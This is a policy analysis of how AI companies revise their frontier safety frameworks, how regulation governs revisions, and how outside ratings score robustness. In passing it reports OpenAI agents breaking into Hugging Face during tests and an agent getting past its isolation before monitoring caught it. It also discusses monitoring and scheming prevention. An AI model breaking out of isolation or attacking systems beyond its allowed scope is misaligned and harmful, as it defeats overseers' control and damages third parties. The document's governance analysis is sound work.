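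A clause that requires revision before models reach the next threshold is better suited to fast progress, because the deadline comes sooner when models improve faster, but such clauses have a poor record. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, but the October 2024 version of its policy no longer contained that deadline. In April 2025, OpenAI forecast an update but did not promise one, and Astra reached Critical before the update came.

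### When a rival has no safeguards

The case for a clause tied to rivals is clearest for misuse. If a competitor sells a model that gives anyone detailed help with a biological weapon, Larch's refusals protect hardly anyone, because an attacker can use the other model. Larch's developer also loses customers. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which makes the related point that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

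The argument is much weaker for other dangers. If two companies each have a model that might escape their control, the first model doesn't make the second harmless. A rival's poor security also doesn't justify letting thieves copy Larch's weights, particularly if Larch is the more capable model.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, has the strictest conditions of the clauses Stelling and colleagues discuss. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own safeguards in that area of capability, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

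The last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's score 80 when a rival releases a model whose safeguards score 60. OpenAI could drop to 61. A rival with the same clause could not respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above 61. But if a third company releases a model at 20, both could fall to 21.

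Other versions of the clause lack this floor. Under the 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones and its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Small additions can accumulate under such a rule. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

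AI Lab Watch does not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but still supports the clause that allows OpenAI to lower them. A company that can openly lower its safeguards may find it easier to admit that they are inadequate. Without such a clause, it might lower them secretly.

The common standards that OpenAI has since proposed could make such clauses less necessary. If every leading developer had to meet the same standard, each would have less reason to keep an exception in case its rivals are careless.

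### Anthropic, from 2023 to version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. The board of directors must approve changes to the policy, and Anthropic also consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Besides the March 2025 changes to its safety margins, two later revisions weakened commitments.

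On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had required the company to protect a model's weights from theft by its own employees, among others. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated insiders", including employees who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted this, because outsiders did not know how many employees the exception covered. He also argued that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

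Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard. The change came before the commitment applied, but Anthropic probably knew by then that it soon would. This timing doesn't show that the change was wrong, since a company is especially likely to discover that a rule is impractical when it first tries to follow it, but it does mean that the stricter version never protected a model.

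Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the old commitment, the company promised roadmaps of planned safeguards and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Stelling and colleagues also mention the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If an unfavourable result means an automatic halt, staff have a strong incentive to interpret the result favourably.

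When Anthropic made the change, it had not announced any model that needed safeguards it could not provide, so the commitment had not yet visibly applied. Stelling and colleagues present the revision as an example of transparency because Anthropic explained it at length. However, a well-explained change can still remove protection. The new rule is weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

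### OpenAI, from 2023 to the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives practical reasons for the revision. Advances in reasoning allowed OpenAI to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It also wanted clearer criteria for choosing which risks to track.

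Some changes made the framework stronger. AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misbehaviour by models that OpenAI uses internally, a subject to which the 2023 version devoted one sentence. Other commitments became weaker or disappeared:

- **Outside audits.** In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its test results. Under the new version, outsiders evaluate a model only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testing is feasible.
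- **Forecasting.** The 2023 version suggested that OpenAI would predict when models would reach a threshold and prepare safeguards in advance. The 2025 version has much less on this.
- **Unknown risks.** The 2023 version provided for a "dedicated workstream" to identify new categories of risk. OpenAI replaced this with criteria for tracking a category and a list of research categories.
- **Persuasion.** OpenAI removed its thresholds for persuasion because the risk did not meet the new criteria.

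The promise of audits had been in force for 16 months, but AI Lab Watch claims that OpenAI ignored it and considers the new wording "weaker but more honest". If that is right, then the revision made the text match what the company was already doing. Outsiders would have lost little actual protection, although they can no longer hold OpenAI to the promise.

Critics disagree about the other removals. Stelling and colleagues consider the lack of a process for finding unknown risks a serious gap, and point out that OpenAI once had one. AI Lab Watch welcomed the removal of the "unknown unknowns" category, saying that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. AI Lab Watch also agreed with removing persuasion, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for doing so unconvincing. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but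 thinks OpenAI would still be responsible for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI announced the next revision of its framework on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning about Astra. According to Constantin, the company's reason was a mismatch between its current systems and a document that mostly dates from December 2023. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI did not see its new safety measures solely as a response to the break-in. It is unclear how extensive the revision will be. Several outlets called it a rewrite, while Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the framework.

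As of late November 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Later that month, it said it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. On 18 November, it described new safety reviews and stricter requirements during training, but presented them as current practice and not as a new version of the framework.

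Meanwhile, the old text remained in force, but its meaning may have shifted without a revision. The April 2025 framework calls for a halt, yet Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow development, as its framework required. OpenAI described measures to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Another passage in the framework gives this milder reading some support, because it requires only sufficient safeguards during development. But a developer that chooses the more convenient of two readings can weaken a commitment without editing the text, and a change log will not record this.

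The delay also raises the question of who is responsible for revising the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the team did lose staff or authority, OpenAI would have been less able to update its rules just as a model was approaching the highest threshold.

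Promises made outside a framework can be even easier to revise. Altman's pledge on access for outside assessors, for example, had no version number or revision clause, so OpenAI had no set procedure to follow if it wanted to change it. When OpenAI announced its first agreements with assessors in November, it linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. To Mowshowitz, the company appears to be retreating from that stronger commitment, although he hopes the agreements are a step towards it.

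### Weakened wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that covered only future models. It planned to revise the draft within three months, but missed that deadline, as TechCrunch reported in May. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the revised framework in August.

Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions, and also compared Google DeepMind's frameworks from February and September 2025. They could do this because both companies revised their frameworks during the study.

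| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams test safeguards | xAI "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI research gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
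| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so |

These changes lowered the companies' scores on several of the study's criteria. Stelling and colleagues conclude that some developers made their commitments weaker or less specific "without clear justification". They acknowledge that the companies may have learned that the original commitments were poorly designed, or may have changed only what they publish. They score written commitments, so replacing "will" with "may" lowers a score even if staff practice stays the same.

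Revisions can also strengthen one part of a framework while weakening another. xAI's August text made release conditional on a model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September. Outsiders therefore have to compare individual clauses, because a longer or more detailed framework may still have dropped an important commitment.

It is unclear whether xAI's commitment to outside testing ever applied. Grok 4 came out while only the draft framework existed, but that draft was limited to future models and may not have covered it. Because the framework stayed in draft, xAI could publicise a commitment for six months without clearly being bound by it.

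### What the law requires

The EU Code and SB 53 now regulate how companies revise their frameworks.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Earlier review | If the developer has reasonable grounds to think the framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined | According to criteria that the developer sets in its framework |
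| Explanation | A change log explaining how and why the framework changed | A published justification for any material change |
| Deadline | The AI Office receives the update within five business days of its confirmation | Within 30 days of the change |

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises an assessment at least every 12 months from the date each set of rules took effect. For SB 53, the first is due by 1 January 2027. The company's legal department oversees updates, and OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. If an assessment under the EU Code finds that the company has not followed the framework, OpenAI must draw up and carry out a plan to correct this.

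Both sets of rules make it harder to weaken a commitment quietly. If xAI's August 2025 changes had come a year later and counted as material, SB 53 would have required the company to justify them. But the law sets no standard for a good justification, so it might be enough for a company to say that its competitors do not do the same. Developers also have 30 days after a change to publish their justification, so a developer could loosen a rule, release a model the next day, and give its reasons four weeks later.

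The duty to justify changes may also apply only to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designated under SB 53. In that case, OpenAI could publish a new Preparedness Framework without giving reasons. It did include a change log in April 2025, before any law required one.

### Five tests for a revision

A good revision process makes it hard to weaken a commitment for the wrong reasons but easy to correct a mistake. Five tests can help outsiders judge whether a change was more likely a response to new knowledge or a weakening of the commitment.

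| Test | Why it helps | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company cite new evidence about the danger or the safeguard? | A company that has learned something should be able to describe it | Cite only the studies that favour the change |
| Does it publish a change log with the old and new wording? | Readers can see what disappeared | Describe a removal as a "clarification" |
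| Does it give notice before the change takes effect? | Critics can object in time | Give notice and ignore the objections |
| Does somebody outside the company approve it? | The decision no longer rests only with people who profit from it | Choose a sympathetic reviewer |
| Does the old rule still apply to decisions already under way? | The company can't escape a rule that has just begun to bind | Start a new project under the new rule |

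The evidence has to be about safety. A developer may learn that a safeguard is expensive or that its rivals don't use it. These can be good reasons to change a policy, but they aren't evidence that the model is less dangerous than the developer thought.

The final test is the most powerful because it removes much of the motive for weakening a commitment. Rewriting the promise saved the developer $40 million only because the new rule applied to Larch. If Larch had stayed under the old rule, the developer would have gained nothing from the June change except any savings on later models. A framework could include a standing rule that stricter requirements take effect immediately but looser ones apply only to models that have not yet begun their final round of tests.

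This would sometimes be wasteful. If the developer discovered in June that its biology test was worthless, it would still have to treat Larch as High until the next model arrived. An outside reviewer could be allowed to grant an exception then, as long as the developer published the reviewer's reasons before it released the model.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion in April 2025 shows how the tests work in practice.

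| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Largely failed, because OpenAI argued from its new criteria and not from new findings about persuasion |
| Change log | Passed |
| Notice | Failed, because OpenAI announced the change on the day the new version was dated |
| Outside approval | Not shown, although OpenAI drew on outside experts' advice for the revision |
| Old rule for decisions under way | Failed, because OpenAI released its o3 model the next day under the new version |

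The timing matters because OpenAI had rated earlier models, including o1, "medium" for persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model rated higher than that only after safeguards had reduced its risk to "medium" or lower.

Even so, these results don't show that OpenAI removed the category so that it could release o3. No public evidence shows that o3 would have rated higher than o1, and AI Lab Watch, which is generally very critical of OpenAI, thought the removal was right. But because of the failed tests, outsiders cannot rule out that motive. OpenAI could have addressed most of the doubt by testing o3 under the old persuasion rules and publishing the result.

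### Planned adaptation

Governments face the same problem when they regulate risks that scientists do not yet understand well. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" for policies in which the regulator commits in advance to reconsider a rule and makes a systematic effort to produce the evidence needed for that review.

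The American Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. An independent committee of scientists advises on each review, and the agency must explain any important departure from the committee's recommendations. After the EPA set its first limits for fine particles in 1997, critics questioned the studies behind them. An independent institute funded by the government and the car industry had the studies' data reanalysed, and in 2000 it published results that largely supported the earlier findings.

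A review schedule alone did not keep the EPA's limit for lead in the air up to date. The agency set the limit in 1978 and was supposed to review it every five years, but did not tighten it until 2008. It cut the limit by 90% that year, after an environmental group had sued over the overdue review. The five-year deadline was useful mainly because somebody outside the agency could enforce it.

AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. For its research categories, for example, OpenAI has committed to producing evidence as well as reviewing it. But its framework sets no date for these reviews, and no outside committee advises on them or can demand an explanation if OpenAI rejects its advice.

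A developer could also state in advance which evidence would change a rule. When Larch's developer sets its 70% line in January, it could commission a laboratory trial with results due in December, and publish in advance which results would lead it to raise, lower or keep the line. If novices using models that score 60% did much better than novices using a search engine, the line would have to come down. The developer would commit to these responses before it knew whether its next model would score 58% or 72%, so it would have much less opportunity to choose a rule that suited the model.

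## How external ratings score unknown risks and safeguard failure

Comparing frameworks clause by clause takes days, so governments, investors and journalists often rely on outside ratings. Three raters have scored several developers side by side. Each covers parts of robustness, but none gives it a separate score.

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. AI Lab Watch (2025) is a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled alone.

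| | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 12 published frameworks | Nine companies | Seven companies |
| Evidence | The text of the framework only | Public documents, benchmarks, press reports and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Public information about what companies do |
| Scorers | Four researchers | Seven outside experts | Stein-Perlman |
| Items | 65 criteria | 37 indicators in six domains | Seven categories of criteria |
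| Weights | Fixed | Each expert decides within a domain | Fixed |

SaferAI's study scored 2025 versions of companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's from April, Anthropic's version 2.2 from May, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September. It therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the study's figures describe the 2025 frameworks and are not SaferAI's latest ranking. AI Lab Watch is older still, because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

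### How much robustness counts

SaferAI divides its total score equally between identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Multiplying its weights at each level gives 5% of the total for finding unknown risks before release, 5% for checking that safeguards still work, and 1.25% for looking for new risks after release. A developer that did none of these three things could still score almost 89%.

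Several smaller items also relate to robustness. Procedures for handling incidents are worth about 1.6%, and the frequency of tests is worth 1.25%. Allowing for improvements that users discover after a test, which includes setting a safety margin, is worth 0.75%. Justifying the developer's pairs of thresholds and safeguards is worth another 3.25%, and a margin for error can also earn credit there.

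No criterion directly covers whether safeguards share a cause of failure or whether the developer rehearses its framework. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics, such as the one by Alaga and colleagues. This is doubtful for robustness, because a developer could earn full marks with a refusal system, a classifier and a monitor that all share the same weakness.

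The AI Safety Index averages scores from six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. That domain's four indicators match SaferAI's four dimensions. If the experts used SaferAI's weights within the domain, the three main robustness items would make up about 2% of a company's overall grade. The index covers more of robustness than those three items, because indicators in other domains address elicitation, monitoring of models inside the company and incident response, but readers can't derive a separate robustness grade from it.

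AI Lab Watch gives the most weight to risk assessment (27%) and preventing scheming (21%), where a model secretly works against its developer. None of its seven categories is specifically about unknown risks or responding after a safeguard fails.

### SaferAI's results

SaferAI scores each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A score of 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The last column of the table combines the three main robustness items using SaferAI's own weights:

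combined score = (4 × unknown risks + 4 × safeguard checks + new risks after release) ÷ 9

| Developer | Overall | Unknown risks before release | Safeguard checks | New risks after release | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 43% | 5% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 43% | 10% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 21% | 25% | 15% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 20% | 63% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 23% | 10% | 11% |
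| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
| Median | 18% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 8% |

Every developer except Cohere did worse on these items than overall. The median fell from 18% to 8%.

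For full marks on unknown risks, a developer would need both an internal process and one run by outsiders before release, and would have to describe the time, access and expertise that each team gets. No framework came close to full marks, and nine of the twelve scored zero. Of the other three, Amazon's and G42's suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA's suggested that it might test for "emerging risks".

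The item on new risks after release covers both looking for these risks and adding them to the risk assessment. Meta and Cohere scored 50% on looking for them, and nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Meta scored 75% on adding the risks it finds, while Cohere scored zero.

These marks are generous given what Meta and Cohere promise. Meta doesn't say how often it will hold its threat-modelling workshops, and its process for adding a risk starts only if a model could take someone through a whole attack, so a model that helped with nine steps out of ten would not qualify. Cohere promises continuous monitoring to identify risks, but mostly looks for security flaws.

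Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on checking safeguards. OpenAI scored higher on having outsiders review its methods, though it firmly commits to this only for security. Anthropic scored higher on letting outsiders repeat its tests, because it promised to share the materials. None of the 12 developers promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. This high standard explains a low score overall but not why robustness scores lower than the rest.

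A better explanation may be that developers have few good examples to copy. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best commitment any company has made on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 34% on the three robustness items. A company can copy a rival's risk committee, but it would have to design its own process for finding unknown risks.

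The third-place ranking of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, deserves extra caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 got favourable treatment.

### The Summer 2026 index

The institute's panel includes machine learning professors and governance specialists. Each expert grades the domains closest to their own field, and the institute averages the grades but keeps the individual ones confidential. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026.

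The table compares the grades for safety frameworks with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the summer before.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- |
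| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Most grades rose, although the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. Of the four, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gained the most. Companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the experts may have given more weight to wider coverage than to the weakened or withdrawn pledges. The panel's membership had also changed slightly, and a new expert can shift a company's average grade even if the company has not changed.

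The domain grade doesn't depend solely on frameworks, either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, so SaferAI would have had nothing to score, but the institute still rated them and attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

The index reaches a similar general conclusion to SaferAI's study: frameworks often lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The two assessments are not fully independent, because SaferAI supplied the index's indicators and some of the underlying evidence. The panel did its own scoring, but both assessments could still have missed the same faults.

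### Why Meta scored 21% and 5%

SaferAI placed Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). According to Stelling and colleagues, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch's scorecard of 13 July 2025 gives Google DeepMind 21% and shows where its 16-point lead over Meta comes from.

| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Share of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
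| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Almost half the gap comes from risk assessment and about a quarter from safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for research papers or for tests that a company has run but not promised to repeat. Its first ratings, in 2024, counted such documents, but SaferAI then narrowed its scope, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned.

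When only the text of its framework is judged, Meta gains points mainly for publishing threat scenarios, describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, and committing more clearly to stopping development if its safeguards fail. Meta scores nearly six points more than Google DeepMind on these three items combined. Google DeepMind makes up most of that difference by covering more risks and describing its safeguards better.

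Wording also affects the scores. SaferAI marks down phrases such as "we may consider", which appear throughout Google DeepMind's framework. The framework's score will be too low if the company regularly does what it says it may do.

Meta's lead is also fragile. One criterion, worth 4% of the total, covers whether a company publishes its models of how harm could occur. Meta scored 50% on it. If the researchers had rated Meta's scenarios one step lower, at 25%, its total would have dropped by one percentage point and it would have lost the lead. Changing the weights could reverse the order too. If treating risks counted for 40% of the total and the other three dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would score about 22% and Meta 21%.

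In summer 2025, the AI Safety Index panel gave the two companies' frameworks the same grade, D+, but graded Google DeepMind higher overall. These grades are a rough check, but they fit the view that the two frameworks were about equally good on paper and that the companies differed mainly in what else they did.

Readers need both kinds of rating to judge robustness. A written promise gives no protection if the company doesn't keep it, and a company can quietly drop a good practice it never promised to continue.

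### Whether a high score means lower risk

Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a framework contains a commitment, but not its quality. A developer can earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find problems. A developer may also break its commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

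OpenAI ranked second on SaferAI's list, one point behind Anthropic, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had scored highest, at 90%, for its methods of drawing out a model's abilities, but Pachocki said that OpenAI had underestimated the model. It had also tied for first on checking safeguards, though nobody had turned on monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

Other scores fit the event better. OpenAI got 25% for its incident escalation procedures, and staff who received warnings let the tests continue. But a study with 65 criteria will contain a low score to match almost any failure, so a match found afterwards is weak evidence.

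The case shows that a highly ranked developer can still have a serious loss of control, but not that the ratings are useless. Suppose a developer near the top has a 10% chance of such an incident in a year if the ratings are informative, and every developer has a 20% chance if they are not. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after one incident at a highly ranked developer, still see a one-in-three chance that the ratings are informative. These percentages are invented, but one event would rarely justify a much bigger change of mind. The developer's score of 33% was also too low to suggest that it was safe.

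Counting more incidents without adjusting for exposure would make the comparison with ratings more misleading. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed break-ins during outside tests in the summer of 2026, and they hold four of the top five places on SaferAI's list. This is more likely because they have highly capable models and send them for the riskiest tests than because better frameworks cause break-ins. Cohere ranks last, but if its models could not carry out such an attack, we can infer little from that rank about its chance of an incident.

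A fair test of the ratings would compare incidents per thousand risky test runs at companies with similar models, and would specify in advance which scores should predict which failures. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, the result would remain uncertain for years. Counting attempts that a safeguard blocked would provide more data, if companies agreed to report them.

The written comments may be more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 index on 3 June, five weeks before the attack. It gave OpenAI the highest marks for risk assessment, but also advised the company to assess the risks of internal use before deploying models widely to its own staff. This advice did not exactly fit the model that did most of the damage, because only a few employees used it. But the advice did identify internal use as an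 area to improve, which a grade of C+ could not do.

Stein-Perlman takes a similar view of his own scorecard. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he writes that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he considers the numbers much better than nothing.

### A trial grading with the 2024 rubric

Nobody appears to have graded a real framework with the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues, whose study extends into 2026, describe it as a proposal that its creators did not apply. The AI Safety Index is closest to the survey that the rubric recommends, since outside experts assign letter grades, but those experts use different criteria. The index doesn't mention holding the workshop that a Delphi study would require. None of the three raters has done an audit with access to confidential information.

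Suppose two fair-minded experts, Ana and Ben, grade the robustness of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which was apparently still in force in late November 2026. Ana judges only the text, as SaferAI does, while Ben also considers how OpenAI has used it. On the rubric's scale, a C means the framework meets the core of a criterion but leaves notable gaps. A D means it meets only part of the criterion, with major gaps, and an E means it barely meets the criterion.

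| Indicator | In the framework's favour | Against it | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margins | Treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability | Sets no distance between test scores and capability thresholds, and no fixed interval between tests | D | C |
| Redundancies | Combines automated tests with deeper ones, and lists several types of safeguard | Calls these "potential safeguards" and requires no check for shared causes of failure | D | C |
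| Stress testing | Allows outsiders to stress-test safeguards | Requires no exercise that tests the framework itself, and drops the earlier drills | F | E |
| Revisions | Provides for reviews when OpenAI learns something significant | Sets no deadline for a review or for acting on one | C | D |

Ana and Ben disagree about safety margins because OpenAI has been more cautious than its safety framework requires. It applied safeguards to several models when it merely couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Ben gives OpenAI credit for this, but Ana replies that it could stop at any time without breaking a rule.

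On redundancies, Ben cites the September 2026 incident, in which monitoring caught an agent that had got past its isolation. Ana's D seems easier to defend, because the framework did not specifically require that monitoring and one success doesn't show how often the layers would fail together.

Ben and Ana disagree about what counts as stress testing. Ben gives a little credit for tests of safeguards because they can expose weaknesses in the framework, while Ana gives none because the indicator concerns the framework itself.

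OpenAI's grade for revisions is lower when raters consider its practice. Ana finds the written review process reasonable and notes that OpenAI published a change log. Ben observes that Astra reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had written the standards for it, and that the rewrite announced in August was still unfinished three months later.

The rubric doesn't specify how to combine the indicators. If an A is worth five points and an F zero, Ana's average is 1.75 and Ben's is 2.25, so both would give the framework a D for robustness. They would appear to agree even though they disagreed about all four indicators. If they used the lowest indicator grade, Ana would give the framework an F and Ben an E. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart and that the rubric doesn't weight its criteria. The same problems arise with the indicators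 within each criterion.

Ana and Ben could settle some of this in a workshop by agreeing beforehand whether practice counts, or by grading the framework's text and the company's conduct separately. They still could not determine what a company does in private. If an auditor found that OpenAI had held private tabletop exercises every quarter and corrected the faults they exposed, Ben would have good reason to raise his E, perhaps to a C, but Ana would keep her F until OpenAI wrote the exercises into its framework.
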